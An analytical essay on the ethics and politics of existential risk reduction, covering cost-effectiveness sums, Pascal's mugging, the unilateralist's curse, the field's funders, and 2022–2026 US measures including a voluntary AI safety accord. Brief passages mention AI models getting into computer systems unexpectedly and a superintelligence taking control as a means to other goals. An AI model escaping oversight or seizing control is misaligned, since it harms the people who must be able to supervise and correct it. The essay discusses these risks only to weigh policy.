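In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, Matheny (2007) estimated the cost-effectiveness of a $20 billion system for finding and deflecting asteroids. He assumed that the system would halve a one-in-a-million chance of extinction this century, and that humanity would otherwise survive for another 1.6 million years with ten billion people alive at a time. That future would contain 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> years of life, so cutting the risk by one in two million would save an expected 8 billion years, at $2.50 each. American health programmes often pay more than $100,000 per year of life saved. Even if humanity had only a thousand years left, the asteroid system would cost $4,000 per year of life saved.

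*How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects*, by Newberry, later built on Matheny's work and sorted asteroids by diameter, the best guide to how much damage they would do. Greaves and MacAskill put the expected cost of the early asteroid searches at 14 cents per life saved, about 36,000 times cheaper than bed nets.

Effective altruists turned such comparisons into advice. If one cause saves lives thousands of times more cheaply than another, a donor or job seeker who ignores the difference gives up most of the good they could have done. *The case for reducing existential risks*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, proposes that "our first priority should be to survive". It cites a survey in which over 30 per cent of Americans put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1 in 10 million. Researchers who study the subject think the chance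 is more than a thousand times higher. Effective altruists infer that one more person can achieve an unusual amount in a field that most people ignore, and some who accepted this funded new research organisations.

Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*, doubt that preventing extinction is uniquely cost-effective. Suppose every couple always has two surviving children. Saving one child then adds a person to every later generation, and saving 1 per cent of humanity adds as many future lives as lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point. This no longer holds if the population soon returns to the level that land and other resources allow. Still, most people who count future generations do so only when assessing extinction risk, and donors ought to count them when assessing bed nets too.

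### The mugger's promise

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines an unarmed mugger who asks a man called Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day and puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at 10<sup>−16</sup>. If the mugger promises 10<sup>18</sup> happy days, the expected value is 10<sup>−16</sup> × 10<sup>18</sup> = 100 days, so Pascal, who always maximises expected value, should hand over the wallet.

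It would help if Pascal could trust promises less in proportion to their size, but Yudkowsky had explained in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) why this is difficult. He used a notation from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, in which 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. The extra arrow makes the promise vastly larger but hardly more complicated, so a theory that assigns probability by simplicity gives the larger promise almost the same probability.

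In a later dialogue, *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger warns that humanity will die out within a few years unless Pascal obeys him. If any chance of preventing extinction outweighs everything else, Pascal would have to obey anyone who told him such a story.

The EA Forum entry *Pascal's mugging* replies that high stakes do not make a mugging unless the probability is also tiny, and that working on existential risk is more like voting. A voter in a large country has almost no chance of deciding an election, though the voters together certainly decide it. Similarly, a donor's share in the $10 billion programme is minute only because so many people divide the work. The whole programme has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing extinction, and people guard against smaller dangers when they fasten a seat belt for a short drive.

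That is convincing for the 10<sup>16</sup> lives, which only require humanity to survive on Earth. It is much less convincing for the 10<sup>38</sup>, which require computer minds to fill the supercluster. Somebody who thinks this very unlikely, but still multiplies the probability by the number of lives because that number is so large, is reasoning much as Pascal does.

Ignoring tiny probabilities would stop the mugger, but this rule has the same weakness as the precautionary rule that Vredenburgh criticised, since many small risks can add up to a large one. Some philosophers argue instead that the mugger's promise cancels out, because another stranger might just as well reward Pascal for refusing. That seems right for magic, but it doesn't apply to asteroid defence, since nobody has reason to think that watching for asteroids is as likely to cause an impact as to prevent one.

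### The centuries after this one

Thorstad accepts expected value and the importance of future people for the sake of argument, and objects to the arithmetic. In *High risk, low reward*, he supposes that humanity faces a 20 per cent risk of extinction in every century. The chance of surviving this century is 0.8, the chance of surviving the next as well is 0.64, and so on. The expected number of further centuries is

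0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 4

Now remove this century's risk entirely and leave the rest:

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5

So even eliminating all of this century's risk would add only one century to the expected future. The gain would also be one century if the risk were 2 per cent in every century. A high estimate of the risk therefore does not make a given proportional reduction more valuable. It makes a reduction of one percentage point less valuable, because humanity would be more likely to perish in a later century if it survived this one.

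Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>16</sup> lives requires humanity to survive for ten million centuries. In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad points out that even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long requires an existential risk of no more than about two in a million per century. On this model, the reduction in risk that Bostrom describes as very small would be enormous and permanent.

The correction also changes practical estimates. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological extinction by a hundredth. One of their three models put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad adds a 20 per cent risk per century from all causes, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending also reduces the risk only in this century, the cost is between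 $35,000 and $100,000, compared with about $100 for the best health charities.

A $1,000 donation does more good than these figures suggest. With a 20 per cent risk in each century, lowering this century's risk by 1 in 10,000 adds 0.0001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.0005 of a century to humanity's expected future. At ten billion lives a century, that is 5 million lives, and the donor's ten-millionth share is half a life, or $2,000 per life. This compares well with bed nets if the programme is that effective, but it is 200,000 times the one cent per life implied by Bostrom's figure.

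Defenders of the original sums usually reply that the danger is temporary. Thorstad agrees that this could justify the sums, but only if the risk soon falls almost to zero. If the risk stays at 20 per cent per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1 per cent, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If it stays at 20 per cent for twenty centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century. He compares this to a person facing a 20 per cent daily chance of dying, who should do everything possible to survive if the danger lasts a weekend, but might as well enjoy the time left if it lasts a year.

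He also doubts the usual reasons for expecting safety soon. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but a hostile superintelligence that controlled the Earth would probably attack those settlements too. Greater unity among nations would help governments consider everybody's interests, but the largest countries each already contain over 15 per cent of humanity, so unity could increase their governments' concern only by a limited amount.

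Thorstad sets aside the possibility that a superintelligence could protect humanity from other dangers. A forum post, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, concentrates on it. The post argues that building superintelligence is a danger people pass through once, unlike nuclear war, which threatens them for as long as the weapons exist. It puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10 per cent. If people who survive this century have a 5 per cent chance of then being safe for ten million centuries, removing a 20 per cent risk now would add an expected 0.2 × 0.05 × 10,000,000 = 100,000 centuries.

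When a reader asked why the figure was 5 per cent, the post's author called it a subjective judgement. But the result stays large at a tenth or even a hundredth of that figure, and ruling out lasting safety altogether would require considerable confidence. Thorstad has shown that the astronomical sums depend on an assumption about lasting safety, and anyone who quotes them should state it.

A donor can also assess existential risk reduction without considering the far future. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, a 2018 forum post, counts only the 7.6 billion people then alive, who had an average of 32.5 years left to live. If they all died, 247 billion years of life would be lost, so lowering the chance of immediate extinction by one in a million would save an expected 247,000 years. A project that did this for less than about $25 million could match the best health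 charities. Some projects might meet that threshold, but each would need evidence that it does.

### When acting alone does harm

These calculations all assume that the person's act reduces the danger. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how well-meaning people can increase it instead. Suppose that five laboratories have each discovered how to make a virus deadlier, that publishing would do more harm than good, and that each has an independent 10 per cent chance of judging otherwise. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41 per cent, as with the five governments that might each wrongly see an emergency. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or especially careless, because the outcome depends on the most optimistic laboratory, and the more laboratories there are, the more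 mistaken that laboratory is likely to be.

In 1859 many Australian landowners could have released wild rabbits. One of them, Thomas Austin, thought a few would do little harm and released them. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The same problem arises when any one party can block a good action. If five governments must all ratify a good treaty and each has a 10 per cent chance of rejecting it, the treaty again has a 41 per cent chance of failing.

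Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. People can share their evidence and reasoning before acting, though this may be impossible when the information is itself dangerous. They can also lower their own estimate of the action's value, as a sensible bidder does at an auction, where the winner is often the person who has overvalued the goods most. Someone who alone wants to go ahead should ask how reliable their estimate is, given that everyone else's is lower. Or they can keep their opinion and let the group decide.

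| Who decides in the laboratory example | Chance of a harmful publication |
|---|---|
| Each of the five for itself | 41% |
| One of the five on behalf of all | 10% |
| A majority of the five | 0.9% |

Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias. A vote does much better, because three of the five people would have to make the same mistake. The benefit shrinks if they all rely on the same faulty evidence. People who cannot hold a vote can try to imagine the result.

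Deciding who should vote is harder. Scientists who thought the research too dangerous may never have learned to do it, so a vote among those able to publish would leave out some of the most cautious people. If millions of others would bear the consequences, they also have a claim to be heard.

The principle would also have ruled out Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, since most officials with access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that punishment, loyalty and the wish to fit in already hold dissenters back. Bostrom and colleagues admit that the bias towards action may have been useful when those pressures were stronger, and suggest that a wider group might have voted for the leak. Acting alone is harder to justify when others cannot undo a mistake, such as publishing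 the recipe for a virus.

### Is a drop in the bucket a duty?

In 1975 the philosopher Jonathan Glover questioned the common belief that people have no duty to do something that makes no noticeable difference. He imagined a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people are about to eat. If each bandit steals one bowl of a hundred beans, each has plainly harmed somebody. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, but the village goes just as hungry as before.

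Parfit imagined many wounded people lying thirsty in a desert, and an equal number of others who each have a pint of water. They can pour their pints into a cart, and the water will be shared among all the wounded. If each group has 10,000 people, one pint gives each wounded person about one extra drop. Parfit thought people should still pour, because an act can be right or wrong as part of a set of acts that together help or harm.

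In the bean and water cases, each person's act affects many people slightly, whereas a gift to reduce existential risk will almost certainly change nothing but has a very small chance of preventing a catastrophe. That makes a reason to give easier to find, since the gift has an expected benefit even when nobody else gives. But a reason to give is not necessarily a duty. In a similar case, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 2005 that a person does nothing wrong by taking a wasteful car for a Sunday drive, despite climate change. He thought their duty was to press the government to act.

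Pressing the government takes organisation. Virginia Held, another philosopher, asked in 1970 whether a random collection of strangers can be responsible for anything. In one case she described, passers-by find a man trapped in a collapsed building and cannot agree how to free him. She thought they might not be to blame for failing to carry out any particular plan, but could be to blame for not organising themselves to choose one. Humanity faces much the same problem with dangers that no existing body controls. On this view, a person who joins or supports a group that could decide how to deal with those dangers does more of their duty than one who stockpiles food at home.

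On Bostrom's argument, a utilitarian would have to put existential risk before almost everything else. *High risk, low reward* implies a less demanding duty, because if the danger stays high in every century, the far future has a weaker claim on people today and the poor have a relatively stronger one. The legal philosopher Liam Murphy proposed in the 1990s that people need only do the share that would be fair if everyone did theirs. Shulman and Thornley's package of safety measures would cost at most $400 billion over ten years, or about $120 a year for each American, though a fair share would be more for the rich and less for the poor. A duty to give only a fair share is modest, but if most people ignore it, most of the danger will remain even after the others have done their part.

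### Scientists, firms and officials

Writing about sweatshops in 2006, the political theorist Iris Marion Young proposed that people who share responsibility for an injustice owe different amounts depending on their power, privilege, interest in change and ability to act together. Her criteria apply fairly well to existential risk, but they don't distinguish failing to prevent a danger from creating one, and most moral views treat creating one as worse.

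Scientists are often the first to learn of a danger, and sometimes their own work creates it. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war came, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which, according to Bostrom and colleagues, started the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project because he had decided that he had overestimated the German threat, but the project continued. Beard and Torres name him and Russell as founders of the Pugwash conferences, where he could do more than he had by resigning.

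In 1974 a large group of American researchers agreed together to suspend work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where attendees agreed on guidelines. Each researcher gave up little, because rivals had stopped too. The field's small size and few commercial interests at the time also helped.

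A firm that creates a danger cannot excuse itself by saying that its contribution is too small to matter. If its product adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction, the expected toll is 800,000 deaths among people now alive, most of whom never agreed to the risk and won't share the profits. Its managers may answer that a rival would build the product anyway, but any of Glover's bandits could use the same excuse for taking the beans. If the managers are right about their rivals, the firm has a reason to support rules that bind them; otherwise, it is helping to start the race it uses as an excuse.

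Officials have powers that donors and scientists lack, such as taxing, inspecting laboratories and negotiating with other states. *For the Good of the Globe*, a 2024 paper on states' moral reasons to reduce biological risks, attributes part of the harm from Covid-19 to poor coordination between countries. The pandemic was associated with about fifteen million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Officials also spend public money and use authority lent by citizens, so they are not free to simply follow their own estimates of the far future. They rarely need to, because reducing the risk of extinction also protects people now alive. An official whose decision lowers that risk by one in a million saves 8,000 of them in expectation, a hundred thousand times what the donor achieves with $1,000.

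## Who has acted so far, and on whose authority?

Private donors paid for most of the early work on existential risk because hardly anyone else was interested. Beard and Torres repeat Bostrom's observation that scholars had published far more papers on dung beetles than on human extinction. A handful of people could therefore start work without anyone's permission and shape the whole subject.

### The small organisations

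| Organisation | Founded | Founders | Known backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins | Individual supporters, later effective altruists |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 2005 (closed 2024) | Nick Bostrom | Elon Musk, Open Philanthropy |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 2011 | Seth Baum and Tony Barrett | Private gifts and grants |
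| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | 2012 | Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn | Tallinn, effective altruists |
| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | Max Tegmark, Tallinn and three others | Musk, Vitalik Buterin |

In 2002, the Singularity Institute was raising money to build a superintelligent machine, which it expected to solve problems such as cancer and world hunger. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, quotes its appeals from that year, including the question "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" Beard and Torres date the institute to 2005, which must therefore be too late.

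Bostrom's institute was part of Oxford University, which helped when its staff spoke to officials and journalists. The university also had power over the institute. According to the institute's closing statement, the philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020, and it closed in April 2024.

Effective altruists brought in much larger sums after 2009. Cremer and Kemp list some of these sums in *Democratising Risk*. Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which later launched a $25 million programme on AI safety with support from Buterin, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency. Open Philanthropy, a funder set up by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had given the Future of Humanity Institute over $14 million. By December 2021 it had granted about $37 million for global catastrophic risks in general, $99 million for biosecurity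 and $196 million for risks from AI, though not all of the AI money went to existential risk.

Those three figures add up to $332 million. That is a lot for one donor to spend on a small academic field, but it is less than a thousandth of the $400 billion that Shulman and Thornley want the United States to spend on safety over ten years. People who think the field depends too much on a few rich donors can cite this total, and so can people who think the world neglects the field.

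None of these organisations can make anyone obey them, but some governments have listened. A 2021 report by the UN Secretary-General mentioned existential risks, and Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, referred to Toby Ord. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, passes advice from researchers on existential risk to the British government.

### Laws, promises and a bill

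The United States passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of a defence bill. The act defines existential risk as a risk of human extinction only. It orders the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess catastrophic and existential risks over the next thirty years, to repeat the assessment every ten years, and to plan how to keep civilians alive after a catastrophe. It does not restrict dangerous work by companies or laboratories.

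The department turned to RAND, a non-profit research organisation, which published its assessment in October 2024. RAND covered supervolcanoes, asteroids and comets, pandemics, nuclear war, rapid climate change and AI, and judged that the overall risk had been growing. These threats were similar to those Bostrom listed in 2002, but this time Congress had asked for the list.

On 29 September 2026, US President Trump and six companies that build advanced AI (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It had no deadlines until officials and the companies met again on 3 December.

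According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. The companies are also to announce by that day how they will check that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim to have" an independent committee of its board review its compliance by the same date.

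A company that misses these dates faces no penalty, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The companies will also hire the people who check them. Ordinary firms hire their own financial auditors too, but the law sets the standards for those audits and a regulator can punish a false report. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding rules.

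A much stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, is before Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. According to the libertarian magazine *Reason* that November, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Reason* objected that it would make some existing AI illegal. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

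| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who has to obey |
|---|---|---|
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | Law since 2022 | Federal agencies, which must assess and plan |
| RAND's assessment | Published in 2024 | Nobody, since it is advice |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | Nobody in law, though six companies have given their word |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A bill | Nobody unless Congress passes it |

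The only binding measure of the four requires officials to study the danger and prepare for it. Older treaties on nuclear tests and biological weapons bind the states that ratified them, but no treaty prohibits building a superintelligence.

### Who decides what counts as a danger?

Cremer and Kemp, who study existential risk, think the field has given too much influence to one set of beliefs, which they call the "techno-utopian approach". It combines transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximize total well-being, including by bringing more happy people into existence. They admit that few authors accept all of it, but think that the best-known books and most cited definitions rely on it and that most of humanity would probably reject it.

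They have some evidence for this. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. When the World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2007, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. These figures show that the founders' outlook was unusual, but they are weaker evidence about the researchers of the 2020s, many of whom came to the field through effective altruism or environmental science and never joined a transhumanist group.

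Cremer and Kemp concede that an unusual belief may still be true, but they worry about relying on it to make decisions for everybody. In *The Precipice*, Ord wants humanity to make itself safe first and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient discussion of what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that people need some idea of that potential before they can say what threatens it. A transhumanist may count a slowdown in technology as a danger, while someone else sees it as the way to safety, and governments have to choose between these views before the discussion is over. Ord can answer this objection well for asteroid strikes, which almost everyone wants to avoid, but less well for AI, where the two sides want opposite policies now.

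Cremer and Kemp also fear what governments might do with the idea. Leaders have often used emergencies to take powers that they then kept, and no emergency sounds worse than extinction. The United States passed the Patriot Act, which widened surveillance, 45 days after the September 2001 attacks. The threat of nuclear war led it to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. Cremer and Kemp call this habit the "Stomp Reflex". They cite a study that found more deaths in natural disasters where governments used more emergency powers, even after accounting for the size of the disaster. This correlation doesn't show that the powers caused the deaths, since badly run governments may both use such powers more and handle disasters poorly.

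Another complaint is that researchers give up too easily on stopping dangerous technologies. During the Vietnam War, American forces tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 treaty banned the hostile use of such methods, and military research on them seems to have dwindled. The example is useful, but it was an easy case because nobody was making billions of dollars from changing the weather.

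### Assemblies of ordinary people

*Democratising Risk* proposes that researchers study how likely a catastrophe is separately from how bad it would be, and state their moral assumptions openly. Under its proposals, universities and institutes would recruit people with a wider range of backgrounds and beliefs. Before a government adopted a policy against existential risk, a citizens' assembly would have to discuss it and a larger public would have to approve it.

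Cremer and Kemp give three reasons for involving the public. First, the future belongs to everyone, so everyone should have a say in it. Second, diverse groups solve hard problems better than uniform groups of experts, according to theoretical work by Lu Hong and Scott Page that the political theorist Hélène Landemore has applied to democracy. Third, voters can block a monstrous plan. Cremer and Kemp think it very unlikely that ordinary citizens would sacrifice a billion living people to improve the odds of a galactic utopia by a tiny amount, whereas the techno-utopian approach could recommend it.

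The second reason holds only under certain conditions, as a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet shows in a simple case. If 101 people judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, but that falls to about 2 per cent if each person's chance is only 40 per cent. Citizens may well do better than chance when asked what sort of future they want, since they know their own wishes. It is harder to be confident that they would do so when asked whether mirror bacteria could survive in soil, and an assembly would have to rely for much of its information on the experts it was meant to check.

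The third reason is stronger, although the American examples count against it a little, because a democracy passed the Patriot Act and put nuclear weapons under one person's command. Cremer and Kemp would answer that citizens never debated those decisions properly. They don't explain how an assembly could represent the whole world, or what should happen if one country's citizens accept a risk that their neighbours refuse. Even so, their proposal would suit decisions like the White House accord, which officials and company executives settled between themselves.

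### Money and self-censorship

Cremer and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors over their paper. Some of the disagreement was about whether to publish it, and whether donors would stop funding them and the institutions they worked with. Beard and Torres suspect that some researchers have kept criticisms of effective altruism to themselves for fear that money would go elsewhere. It is hard to tell how common this is, because nobody can count the papers that people decided not to write.

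Drezner expects the problem to persist as long as technology billionaires are the main funders, because scholars will gravitate to them and "resist speaking truth to money". He wants philanthropic foundations to pay for other work on existential risk. Researchers would then have more than one kind of funder, though all of them would still be private and unelected.

### Is existential risk a cover for an ideology?

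Some critics go further than Cremer and Kemp. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the former longtermist Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect machines to surpass human intelligence fairly soon, cosmists hope to settle space and transform humanity, and rationalists belong to a community that Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning.

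Gebru and Torres argue that this bundle of ideas drives the race to build artificial general intelligence, and that the ideas are rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from the research institute that Gebru founded, adds that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement. In this view, the companies build systems that harm marginalised people and concentrate power, and talk of "safety" helps them avoid accountability.

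Julian Huxley's career shows that the historical link is real, but it doesn't show that someone who worries about AI today shares his views on breeding. Gebru and Torres would need evidence about living people for that claim. Their charge about accountability is easier to test, by checking whether companies that warn of extinction also resist rules about the harm their products do now.

Gleiberman instead accuses effective altruism of being a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". In her account, transhumanists in the late 1990s realised that their libertarian politics and boundless optimism put people off. James Hughes advised them in 2002 to stress safety and fairness. Bostrom and others then presented transhumanist technologies as a matter of saving lives and protecting future generations. She says effective altruists later drew newcomers in with malaria nets before introducing them to AI and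 the far future.

She calls one of the techniques "inoculation", in which a movement admits the dangers of its project early to protect it from worse criticism. People who warn that AI could kill everyone, but also say that never building it would be a catastrophe, end up asking for money to build it safely. She adds that the movement's main funders had invested in AI, biotechnology and cryptocurrency, so they stood to gain.

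Gleiberman argues convincingly that many of the same people wanted the same technologies in 1998 and in 2018, and Bostrom has said openly that it would be a tragedy if nobody ever developed machine intelligence. But a Trojan horse requires a plan to deceive, and most of her evidence fits a simpler explanation, that people changed their minds about what mattered most. Ord began by giving away part of his own income, after reading Parfit and Peter Singer on what people owe to strangers. The theory of financial motives also fits some cases much better than others. An investor in AI might like a programme of safety research that leaves the industry free to grow, but would lose a lot of money under the worldwide ban that Yudkowsky now demands.

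Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, follows Cremer and Kemp in objecting that the field prefers speculating about AI to studying disasters for which there are plenty of data. He sees no reason why a program that pursues a fixed goal would aim to dominate. That is a fair reply to stories about power-hungry robots, but the usual fear is of a machine that takes control as a means to some other goal. Grba himself describes a version of this scenario that requires no "will to power".

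### Worry outside the movement

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, doubts that TESCREAL is a single creed. The label covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delaying it causes deaths. Brennan compares this to calling Republicans and Democrats "liberal democrats", a term that would help a medieval peasant see what the parties have in common but would be little help in predicting what either will do. Brennan adds that many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

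Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Whether people expect AI to kill everyone within thirty years determines whether they put it ahead of climate change, whatever they think about future generations. This is mostly right, but Brennan goes too far in saying that the philosophy hardly matters. It matters a good deal to a donor choosing between buying bed nets and slightly reducing the risk of extinction. Brennan also misreports Ord's estimate of one in a thousand for climate change as the chance of human extinction, when it includes catastrophes that people survive. Cremer and Kemp complain that journalists keep making the same mistake with Ord's total of one in six.

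Fear of human extinction is also older than the movement and much more widespread. Winston Churchill published an article called "Shall We All Commit Suicide?" between the world wars. Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* helped start the modern environmental movement, named extinction by nuclear war and the poisoning of the environment as the two central problems of her age. In 1983 the philosopher John Somerville founded a society of philosophers to prevent "nuclear omnicide". Gleiberman says she shares Bostrom's concern about the dangers of new technologies but disagrees with his reasons.

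Funding can affect which questions researchers ask, though it does not change whether a virus could kill everyone. The source of funding matters more when the answers rest on judgement, as Ord's estimate for AI does. Readers then have more reason to ask who produced the estimate, who chose the experts and whether people with different interests reach similar estimates.

### What the public thinks

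Many people outside the field and its donors also worry about AI. In a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, 73 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, as Our World in Data reported that November. A government cannot infer from this what it should do, because people can be somewhat concerned about a danger they think very unlikely, and those who are concerned may support the accord, the ban or neither.

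A smaller Harvard study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), surveyed the audience at a March talk and discussion about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The researchers asked the same questions before and after the event and matched the answers of 89 people.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development goes on unimpeded | 50% | 70% |
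| Agree that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |

People who attend an evening talk about AI killing everyone are not typical, and this audience started with much higher estimates of the danger than the experts and members of the public in earlier surveys. The rise from 93 to 96 per cent amounts to two or three people. The first question also asked what would happen if nobody restrained AI, so someone who answered 70 per cent might expect governments to step in and think the actual danger is much smaller.

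Among people with little prior knowledge, 60 per cent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, a fifth lowered it and nobody raised it. Newcomers may have learned something the experts had already taken into account, or they may have been easier to impress. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cannot show which explanation is right, because it had no comparison group that heard a different talk.

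Cremer and Kemp, who propose assemblies, report that citizens who discuss climate change in depth often become more concerned and readier to act, and they count this in favour of deliberation. The Harvard audience moved the same way after an evening built around one book. Choosing an assembly's members by lot would avoid an audience that selects itself, but the organisers would still choose the speakers, and a government that wanted a particular answer could make it more likely through that choice.
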